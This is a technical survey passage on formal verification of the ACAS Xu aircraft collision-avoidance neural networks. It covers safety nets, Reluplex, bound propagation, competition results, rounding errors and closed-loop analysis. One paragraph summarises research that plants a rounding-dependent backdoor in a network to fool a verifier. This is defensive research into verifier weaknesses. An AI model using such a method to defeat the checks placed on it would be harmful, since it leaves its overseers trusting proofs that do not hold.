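A *safety net* keeps the network but stores the table's entries wherever the network is wrong or might be. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built one for turning advisories in five steps:

1. They divided the encounter states into boxes with neighboring grid points at the corners.
2. For each box, they listed the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
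3. They used verification programs to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in the box.
4. If the network could give an advisory that was not on the list, or the programs could not rule this out, they stored the table's entries for that box.
5. In flight, the system first checks whether the present state is in a stored box. If so, it uses the table's entries, and otherwise it uses the network.

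The guarantee applies to every point inside the boxes, not only to the corners, but it is weaker than exact agreement. In 87 percent of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory. In the others, it may give any of the corner advisories. If one corner has "strong left" and another "strong right", both are acceptable everywhere in the box. The team covered 304,000 boxes, all with τ = 0 and fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. They chose these speeds because the decisions at lower speeds are mostly similar, but this similarity does not prove the guarantee for other speeds. According to Christensen and colleagues, the networks took up about 122 or 218 MB, depending on their design, and the stored corrections took up only 162 or 39 KB.

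Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS with a simpler method. They ran the trained networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. Their paper gives sizes in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5 percent larger than megabytes.

| System | Networks | Stored corrections | Total | Grid points the networks get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
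| HorizontalCAS | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| VerticalCAS | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

The combined system gives exactly the table's advisory at every grid point. In flight, it rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and gives that point's advisory. This exact match does not show that the advisory suits an actual state between grid points, or that the table's advice is good.

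The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB of the full ACAS Xu tables, but their safety nets replace the much smaller tables of the research systems. They also trained the networks to identify only the best advisory, without its score. A plain list with one byte per grid point would hold the same information in 2.2 MB for HorizontalCAS and 36.5 MB for VerticalCAS, less than either safety net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list.

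Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables exactly, without a neural network. They used *binary decision diagrams*, in which a series of yes-or-no tests on a state's grid position leads to an advisory. Neighboring states usually have the same advisory, so many parts of a diagram are identical and need to be stored only once. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, or about 12 MB in all, and the researchers checked the result against every table entry. Part of this saving comes from discarding the scores, but the diagrams are still 30 to 50 times smaller than a plain list of advisories, which takes about 90 MB per table.

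A system without the scores, however, cannot compare them across several intruders, average them over uncertain positions or adjust them with online costs. A system that uses the 45 networks can do all three because the networks approximate the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the lowest cost would add about 15 bits to their encoding and make the diagrams much larger.

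## Proving properties of the networks' outputs

A score table has a finite number of entries, so a computer can check them all. The 45 networks that researchers trained to replace the ACAS Xu table also give scores for every state between the grid points, and there are far too many of those to test one by one. *Reluplex* introduced a program of the same name that can prove a statement about all the inputs in a region at once, and used it to check ten properties of the networks. These properties have since become a standard test for such programs.

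All ten are open-loop properties. They concern the scores a network gives for certain inputs, not how the aircraft move afterward.

### The verification problem

A neural network verifier takes a network, a box of inputs and a forbidden output. The box is defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input, such as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. The forbidden output is defined by linear inequalities, such as the cost of "clear of conflict" being lower than the other four costs. The verifier must find an input in the box that leads to the forbidden output, or prove that none exists.

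If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple way to check the verifier's conclusion that no such input exists.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, which turn an input z into max(0, z). Everything else in the network is linear, and the *simplex method*, a standard technique from the 1940s, handles systems of linear equations and inequalities efficiently. A ReLU unit is also linear once its state is fixed. An *active* unit passes its input on unchanged, and an *inactive* one outputs zero. Checking every combination of states would mean solving 2ⁿ linear problems for n units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network.

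No known method avoids this growth in every case. The researchers proved that the problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for all networks would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each clause of the puzzle requires at least one of three statements a, b and c to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can test this:

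1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

The result is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if all three are false. An input for which every clause gives 1 solves the puzzle.

### How Reluplex delays the guesses

Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it has to guess as rarely as possible. The paper explains it with a network that has one input x, two ReLU units and one output y:

p = max(0, x)

q = max(0, −x)

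y = p + q

The network calculates the absolute value of x. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, which is true only if x is not negative.) Suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables, which may disagree for a while. Let s be the input of the first unit, which should equal x, and t the input of the second, which should equal −x. The program sets everything to zero and then repairs one fault after another:

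| Step | x | s | p | t | q | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y and p | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p is not max(0, s) |
| Raise s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | t is not −x |
| Lower t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and the program never had to guess the state of a unit.

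Repairs alone may not settle a question whose answer is no. Can an input between −1 and 1 give an output of 1.5 or more? When Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it *splits* the problem and examines the unit's two states separately. Suppose it splits on the first unit:

- If the unit is active, x is at least 0. The second unit then outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If the unit is inactive, x is at most 0. The first unit then outputs 0, so y = −x, which is again at most 1.

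Neither case reaches 1.5, so no such input exists. Two cases were enough instead of four because the state of the first unit determined the state of the second. Reluplex uses such dependencies by continually tightening the limits on every variable. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 percent of the units often settled all the others. When the limits contradict each other, Reluplex works out which split caused the contradiction and undoes every later split at once.

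The researchers compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two of the solvers answered none, two answered two each, and one answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, seven in less than 10 seconds each and the other in 93 seconds.

### The ten properties

Each property limits the five inputs of a network and applies only to the networks for certain previous advisories and values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The angles are in radians, and a positive bearing means that the intruder is to the left. Three of the properties, in full, are:

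| | Property 3 | Property 5 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 250 to 400 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Bearing | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −3.142 to −2.356 |
| Relative heading | at least 3.10 | −3.142 to −3.137 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Ownship's speed (ft/s) | at least 980 | 100 to 400 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (ft/s) | at least 960 | 0 to 400 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Previous advisory | any | none | weak left |
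| τ | any, with three exceptions | 0 s | 100 s |
| Requirement | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest cost | Strong right has the lowest cost | Weak left or clear of conflict has the lowest cost |

In property 3, the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The property excludes the three networks where there is no previous advisory and τ is 60 seconds or more. In property 5, the intruder is very close and approaching from the left. In property 8, the intruder is behind the ownship and flying in nearly the same direction, and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds.

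The next table gives the results for all ten. The times are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: cost of clear of conflict at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is not the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
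| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: some turn | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | τ = 100 s: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8 | τ = 100 s after a weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated | 11 |
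| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away after a strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Altogether, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and ran out of time on five questions.

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's advisory differed from the table's. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations, so verification only confirmed it. They planned to retrain the network.

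The 35 violations of property 2 are harder to interpret. The researchers decided afterward that the behavior was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. That bias explains why clear of conflict is not the best choice, but not why it is the worst of the five. The table's penalty for ending an advisory too early may be the reason, since it applies only to clear of conflict. In any case, the property was only a guess at what the designers wanted, and the attempt to prove it showed that the guess was wrong.

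The researchers also tested *local robustness*, meaning that the advisory stays the same when no input changes by more than a small amount δ. They tried five states of one network with values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. In three states the advisory never changed. In the other two it was stable up to 0.025, but Reluplex found a change within 0.05. Such a change isn't necessarily a fault, because any system with more than one advisory has to switch between them somewhere, and a state close to where it switches cannot be robust.

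### Bounds instead of guesses

Later verifiers rely less on solving equations and more on calculating bounds on the output. The simplest way is to follow intervals through the network. In the example, if x is between −1 and 1, then p and q are each between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out an output of 1.5, because the calculation ignores that p and q cannot both be large.

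*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of this connection. It replaces each ReLU unit by a straight line that lies above it. For a unit whose input z is between a negative number l and a positive number u, that line is

max(0, z) ≤ u × (z − l) ÷ (u − l)

In the example, this gives p ≤ (x + 1) ÷ 2 and q ≤ (1 − x) ÷ 2. Adding the two cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. This takes only a few arithmetic operations, whereas Reluplex needed a split to get the same answer. The method also uses lines to bound each unit's output from below, and some verifiers adjust the slopes of these lines to get the tightest result.

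In a larger network the lines are less exact, and the slack adds up from layer to layer. If the final limit is too loose, the verifier uses *branch and bound*. It splits the box of inputs into smaller boxes, or considers a unit's two states separately, and calculates new limits for each part. Smaller boxes give tighter limits because more units stay in one state. The parts don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can work on many at once. Splitting the inputs works well for the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs.

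In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a refinement by the developers of α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier of this type. The refinement removes the parts of a box that cannot contain a counterexample before dividing the rest. On one set of control engineering problems, this reduced the total running time by more than half.

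Other verifiers track the set of possible values through the network, layer by layer. They represent it as a *star set*, a shape bounded by linear inequalities. If the set contains both positive and negative inputs for some unit, an exact analysis splits it in two and tracks each piece. A faster, approximate analysis keeps one slightly larger set. In the example, the exact analysis splits the inputs at zero and finds that each half leads to outputs between 0 and 1.

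### The ten properties in 2026

The yearly competition for neural network verifiers includes the ten properties as a benchmark. The organizers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the others on one network each, which makes 186 questions, and they allow 116 seconds for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results, among others:

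| Verifier | Reported that the property holds | Found a counterexample | Correct answers out of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 |

Three verifiers answered every question, including the five that Reluplex had left open. The run times from 2017 are now outdated. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of property 1. The first 45 entries in the competition's list of run times appear to be for the same property. In those entries, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network, excluding startup time. The star-set verifier nnenum took 1 to 78 seconds without a graphics processor, so better algorithms account for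 much of the gain.

Half the benchmark's questions have become easy enough for SuperSimple to answer, even though its developer deliberately left out branch and bound. The program searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds once and stops if they are too loose.

Faster verification helps people developing a network, because retraining changes the weights and invalidates every earlier proof. Repeating the proofs would have taken another ten days in 2017, but the best verifiers now take minutes.

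The 47 counterexamples represent fewer than 47 faults. If the answers from 2017 are correct, 35 of the counterexamples concern property 2 and one concerns property 8. The other 11 come from the questions that Reluplex had left open and from 15 combinations that the 2017 study had excluded. Some of the excluded combinations apply properties 3 and 4 when there is no previous advisory and the aircraft are at least a minute from losing vertical separation. Giving no advisory may well be correct in those cases.

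### How much the properties cover

Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It covers only encounters in which the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship about 20 feet to the side. The proof shows that the network still advises a turn in these encounters, but by then a turn is too late to prevent an NMAC.

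The property also leaves out some headings that are almost exactly opposite. It requires a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which covers intruders flying within 2.4 degrees of the opposite direction, but only on one side. Equally close headings on the other side have values near −3.14.

Property 5 covers an even smaller region, with headings that span 0.3 degrees and distances that span 150 feet. If property 7 gives the full range of the inputs, this region is about six billionths of the input space by volume, in one of the 45 networks. Volume is a poor measure of importance, but the fraction shows how little of the network's behavior one proof can cover.

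The first four properties, which account for 165 of the 171 questions in the 2017 study, are also very permissive. Properties 3 and 4 accept any turn. Property 1, which took the longest to prove, limits the score of clear of conflict but doesn't require it to be the lowest. Networks that advised a strong left turn in every situation could satisfy all four properties, as long as clear of conflict always had the second-lowest score and that score stayed below property 1's limit.

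The networks can therefore satisfy these properties and still differ from the table at many points. To prove that the networks agree with the table, a verifier needs a requirement for every part of the input range. Damour and colleagues used verifiers this way when they built their safety net.

The properties also do not imply that the aircraft will avoid a collision, as Adler and Jeannin point out in their work on turning maneuvers. Proving that would require a model of the aircraft's motion and would have to cover a whole sequence of advisories. *Reluplex* lists such a proof as future work and suggests combining its method with the safe regions proved for ACAS X.

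A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how likely a violation is. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate lower and upper limits on the probability that a property holds when the inputs are uncertain, for example because of sensor errors. Their program divides the input range into boxes and uses linear bounds to prove that some boxes contain only safe inputs and others only unsafe ones. The probability of a safe output is at least the total probability of the safe boxes and at most 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes.

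Suppose the input x in the small example follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an output y is safe if it is at most 1. If the program proves that all inputs between −0.9 and 0.9 give safe outputs and that those beyond ±1.1 give unsafe ones, the probability of a safe output is between 0.63 and 0.73. The true value is 0.68, and dividing the undecided boxes further would narrow the range. Li and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu networks, among others. For a collision avoidance system, the accuracy of the result depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the real sensor errors.

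### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A ReLU unit with this input would be inactive in one program and active in another.

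Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. The verifier's rounding errors may cause it to miss a counterexample. Even a correct proof about the exact formula may not apply to the software in the aircraft, because that software also rounds.

Reluplex was exposed to the first problem because it used ordinary rounded numbers. Exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 main computing steps, the program measured the accumulated error and, if it exceeded one millionth, rebuilt its equations from the original ones. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. The researchers acknowledge that these precautions do not guarantee a correct answer, so their "proofs" are very strong evidence rather than strict proofs.

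Two papers from 2021 showed that rounding can lead to wrong verification results in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard studied image classifiers. They looked for images that a verifier would only just certify as robust, then searched nearby and found images that the running network misclassified because of rounding, although the verifier had ruled them out.

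In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues built the network itself to make the verifier give a wrong result. They added a backdoor that depends on rounding, so that the network behaves differently when it runs than in the verifier's calculation. A tiny random change to the weights disables this backdoor, but they suspected that similar attacks are possible. They concluded that an exact verifier must account for every detail of how the network's software calculates.

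Neither paper studied ACAS Xu, and both sets of researchers were trying to make the verifier fail. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding should matter only where two advisories have almost the same cost. A verifier can guard against this by proving that the costs differ by a margin too large for rounding to erase. For example, if rounding can change each cost by at most 0.001, proving that the forbidden advisory costs at least 0.003 more than another ensures that the network's software cannot reverse their order. PyRAT's developers state that their program accounts for its own rounding errors on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for graphics processors.

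The competition's organizers faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. In 2026 they ran each one through a fixed version of a standard program. If the result missed the forbidden output by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still received full points, but the counterexample did not count as evidence against a verifier that had reported the opposite. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because the standard program also rounds.

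### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a complicated program and may contain bugs as well as rounding errors. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, nnenum gave one answer that the judges counted as wrong, and a verifier called ACT gave three. Vibecheck, one of the three verifiers with a perfect score, is largely AI-written. Its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

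One way to avoid having to trust the verifier is to have it write down its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. In the small example, the proof that y cannot reach 1.5 consists of three inequalities:

p ≤ (x + 1) ÷ 2

q ≤ (1 − x) ÷ 2

1.5 ≤ p + q

Adding all three inequalities cancels x, p and q and leaves 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false. The checker only has to confirm that the inequalities describe the network and the question, and then add them up. By Farkas' lemma, such a contradiction exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, although the verifier may have to multiply some inequalities by a number first. If the verifier has split the problem into cases, the proof contains one contradiction for each case, and the checker also confirms that no case is missing.

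The Reluplex researchers listed checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added them to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks and obtained a proof in almost all cases with little extra computing time. When a checker confirms a proof using exact arithmetic, the result no longer depends on the verifier's rounding. The proof is still about the exact formula, so it does not account for rounding in the aircraft's own software.

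Ladner and colleagues note that research on proofs of verifiers' answers is growing, but they call such proofs only a longer-term goal for the competition. In 2026, a verifier could still report that a property holds without giving a proof, and the judges counted the answer as correct unless another verifier produced a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, only tests selected inputs and searches for extreme outputs, so it cannot prove that a property holds. It reported that 115 of the ACAS Xu properties hold and received full points for all of them.

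## Verifying the networks together with the aircraft's motion

A network can give a sensible advisory every second and still cause an NMAC, because each advisory changes the situation for the next one. Julian and Kochenderfer found an example in VerticalCAS, their open imitation of ACAS Xa. An intruder is just above the ownship, so the network advises a descent. The pilot, who takes three seconds to respond, is still following an earlier advisory to climb, and the ownship rises past the intruder. The network now advises a climb, which is right for the new position. But the pilot has just begun to act on the descent advisory, and the ownship descends back toward the intruder.

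A test of single outputs would accept every advisory in this sequence. To find the problem, a verifier has to examine the *closed loop*, in which five steps repeat every second:

1. The system measures the state of the encounter.
2. It selects the network for the previous advisory and, in the turning systems, for τ.
3. The network scores every advisory, and the system issues the best one.
4. The pilot responds, and both aircraft move for one second.
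5. The new state, together with the advisory just given, becomes the next input.

With five possible advisories, a one-minute encounter allows about 10⁴² different sequences, far too many to check one by one.

### Testing the networks against the safeable regions

The proofs about continuous motion already cover how the aircraft move, so an open-loop verifier only has to check that the network gives a safeable advisory (one that is safe or that a later advisory can make safe) in every state that has one. This approach has the same gap as the proofs, because another safeable advisory may not be available when the current one expires.

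Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, tried this on nine VerticalCAS networks with Reluplex. They first had to adapt the regions to the networks and the verifier:

- The networks receive τ, the time until horizontal separation is lost, but not the closing speed. An intruder stays within 500 feet for 1,000 ÷ closing speed seconds, which the network therefore cannot know. The researchers assumed the worst, that the intruder never leaves.
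- The regions depend on the ownship's exact vertical rate. The researchers divided the rates into 100 ranges of 2 feet per second and used the worst rate in each.
- The boundaries of the regions are partly parabolas, but Reluplex accepts only linear limits. The researchers replaced the curves with short straight lines, placed so that the unsafeable region could only grow.

Replacing the parabolas with straight lines loses little accuracy. Over one second, a straight line between two points on a parabola with an acceleration of g/4 is never more than about 1 foot from the curve. When the researchers varied the duration of each line from 0.125 to 2 seconds, the number of counterexamples hardly changed.

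They then cut the regions into thin slices and used Reluplex to search each slice for an unsafeable advisory, leaving out states in which no advisory is safeable. The 42,032 searches took 11 hours, and 3,957 of them (9.4 percent) found a counterexample. The unsafeable advisory was "Clear of conflict" in 2,605 of the counterexamples. Each search stops at its first counterexample, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of the state space is unsafe.

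Some counterexamples show real problems, such as a large area where the network gives no advisory although a collision is imminent. Others result from a requirement that no network could meet. In some encounters, the region where only a climb is safeable and the region where only a descent is safeable meet at a single point. The network has to switch advisories exactly there, so any small approximation error produces a counterexample. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states that at least two advisories could make safe, which would give the network some room to switch. This would remove many false alarms, but it would also leave the states with the least margin unchecked.

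Another option is to build a network that cannot violate the condition. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes a predictor that can give only safeable advisories, and reports that it was as accurate as an unconstrained network in a collision avoidance test.

### Following every path forward

Julian and Kochenderfer calculated directly where the aircraft could go. Their method divides the state space into small boxes, called cells, and works as follows:

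1. For each cell, a verifier called ReluVal determines every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
2. The calculation starts with all cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each of these cells and each possible advisory, it finds limits on where the aircraft could be one second later.
4. It marks every cell within those limits as reachable.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 from the newly marked cells until an NMAC becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

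Suppose a level intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the ownship, which is climbing at 10 to 12 feet per second. The network advises a descent, and the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the altitude difference is between

200 − 12 + 6.1 = 194.1 feet and 210 − 10 + 6.1 = 206.1 feet

If the cells are 10 feet tall, this 12-foot range overlaps the cells from 190 to 200 and from 200 to 210 feet, so the method marks all 20 feet as reachable. Such errors build up, but they always make the reachable set too large. If the set contains no NMAC, the real system cannot have one under the model's assumptions. An NMAC in the set may reflect a real danger or just the size of the cells.

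For VerticalCAS, the researchers used 653,600 cells, with the smallest near the intruder's altitude. They ran 52.5 million ReluVal queries on these cells, which took 5.5 hours of processor time. The intruder always flies level. The ownship accelerates at 12.2 feet per second squared after most advisories and at 13.4 after a strengthened one, plus or minus an allowed deviation δ. Without an advisory, it may accelerate upward or downward at up to 3 + δ.

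| Allowed deviation δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | NMAC ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

The standard pilot response is g/4, or 8.04 feet per second squared. Only the row with δ = 5 both includes this response and rules out an NMAC, by a margin of one foot.

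With no deviation, the reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation, so the guarantee against an NMAC holds for as long as the aircraft stay close together horizontally.

The guarantee no longer holds with a three-second pilot delay, even with δ = 0. To model the delay, the researchers let the pilot follow any of the last three advisories, which made the repeated reversals described above possible. When they added an online cost that forbids a second reversal, they could again rule out an NMAC. The developers of ACAS Xa had introduced the same rule years earlier based on simulation results.

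HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was much harder to analyze. Bounds on distance and bearing became too loose after a turn, so the researchers trained new networks that take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates. The analysis took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The ownship flew at a fixed 200 feet per second and the intruder at a fixed 185. If the intruder flew straight and the ownship followed every advisory exactly, the aircraft remained at least 1,046 feet apart.

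This result was fragile. Even a slight deviation in the turn rates made an NMAC reachable. The researchers computed a new score table with a lower penalty for alerts and trained new networks on it. These tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second by both aircraft, but they alerted more often. Two other tests failed:

- When the intruder was as fast as the ownship, the approximation errors let it drift closer than it really could, until an NMAC became reachable.
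- When position estimates could be off by up to 5 percent of the distance, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn. The system could then keep reversing until the aircraft met. This analysis also took about a hundred times longer.

The researchers also tested how long the system could safely ignore an intruder. They could rule out an NMAC if the ownship could still fly straight for 24 seconds and stay at least 2,000 feet from the intruder, but not if it could do so for only 20 seconds. A system handling several intruders could use such a limit to decide which one it can ignore for now.

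The method treats every permitted movement as equally important, so the researchers had to assume narrower limits on the ownship's motion than those in the optimization model. Katz and colleagues later applied their probabilistic bound to networks based on VerticalCAS.

### Searching backward from an NMAC

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied the 45 original ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. Earlier analyses of these networks had calculated forward from only small sets of starting positions. Bak and Tran started with every possible near mid-air collision (NMAC) and worked backward to see whether an encounter could lead to it.

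The assumptions favor the system. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the sensors are perfect. The ownship turns immediately at exactly the advised rate, and flies straight when there is no advisory. Under these assumptions, each second of flight can be reversed exactly.

To avoid analyzing the inside of the networks, Bak and Tran *quantized* the state, which means they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. A network then has only a finite number of possible inputs in any region, and a computer can run it on all of them. The search has four steps:

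1. Divide all NMAC states into small sets. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set and the advisory that led to it, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks there and keep only the states in which they would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states remain, which rules out this NMAC, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

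If the search reaches such a starting point, the program replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft then pass safely, rounding caused the counterexample, and the program repeats the search with smaller steps.

On a computer with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. Bak and Tran published details of four. The last column of the table, calculated from each counterexample's starting positions, shows what the distance would have been if the ownship had flown straight on.

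| Ownship's speed | Intruder's speed | Duration | Final distance | Distance without any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | 309 ft | 493 ft |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | 254 ft | 4,300 ft |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | 499 ft | 56,000 ft |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s | Under 500 ft | 75 ft |

In the second encounter, the intruder approaches from behind and would pass well to one side, but the network advises a right turn that brings the ownship back into the intruder's path. In the third, the aircraft are at different altitudes and will lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. If the ownship flew straight, the aircraft would pass each other long before then and be about 56,000 feet apart when they lost vertical separation. Instead, the network advises right turns for more than a minute, which keeps the aircraft close together. The advisories cause the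 NMAC in both encounters.

Random simulation rarely finds near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Bak and Tran ran simulations in batches of 1.5 million and found an average of 17 NMACs per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when their altitude difference was changing. Most involved a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no NMAC involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

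The researchers also looked for conditions in which the system is safe. With the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search covered 3.7 million sets in about 32 minutes and found no path to an NMAC. This proof applies only to the rounded system, and it checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide NMAC cylinder in half a second, so an NMAC could occur between two checks.

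For comparison with HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and ruled out an NMAC for the rounded ACAS Xu system in 61 seconds. That is at most about 2 hours of processor time across 128 processors, compared with 227 hours for the cell method, but the cell method guarantees safety for the unrounded networks.

### Network, table or assumptions

The paper's title calls the neural network compression unsafe, but Bak and Tran tested only the networks. They did not replay the encounters with the original score table, so they did not show that the table would have done better. In earlier simulations by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, the table and the networks led to about the same number of NMACs.

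The fourth encounter is the best evidence against the networks themselves. A few seconds before the NMAC, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and nothing in the network forces its outputs to match. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. A correctly computed table should have the same scores at both ends.

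The first encounter is less clear. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and Bak and Tran suggest that the range may be too short. The geometry suggests instead that the warning came early enough but the turn was too gentle. When the turn begins, the ownship is about 6,200 feet from the intruder's line of flight, and a strong right turn from then on would have kept it more than 2,500 feet from that line. The network advised a weak right turn for most of the encounter, which gradually brought the ownship onto the line. Only a test with the table could show whether the network learned the weak turn from it.

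The model has no sensor noise or pilot delay, so neither can be the cause. It also leaves out parts of the full system that might have helped, such as online costs and vertical advisories. In three of the four cases, the intruder flies faster than 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per second), the highest speed the published standard covers. The speeds in the fourth are more ordinary, with the unmanned aircraft at 66 knots and the intruder at 231.

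### A benchmark for the closed loop

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turns the problem into eight tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest vary only one quantity, such as the intruder's starting position or heading. The hardest, T8, varies the position, heading and both speeds at once. Harder variants of these tasks add position errors of 100 feet, turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second, delays of up to a quarter of a second, or a detailed model of an F-16 fighter jet.

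Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations of each task. In T8, where both aircraft were at the same altitude and the intruder flew straight, 8 simulations ended in an NMAC, close to the 11 in a million that Bak and Tran had found. When the intruder turned constantly, the rate rose to about 400 to 600 in a million.

The researchers considered full verification of T8 out of reach for the tools of the time. Simulations with aircraft at the same altitude produced NMACs in all eight tasks, so none of them can be proved safe in that case, though a verifier could still identify which starting states are dangerous. With a changing altitude difference, six of the eight tasks had no NMAC in a million simulations, so it may be possible to prove those six safe.

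No one appears to have published results on these tasks since. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues cited a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance in which no method was both complete and scalable.

### Extending a proof about motion to a network

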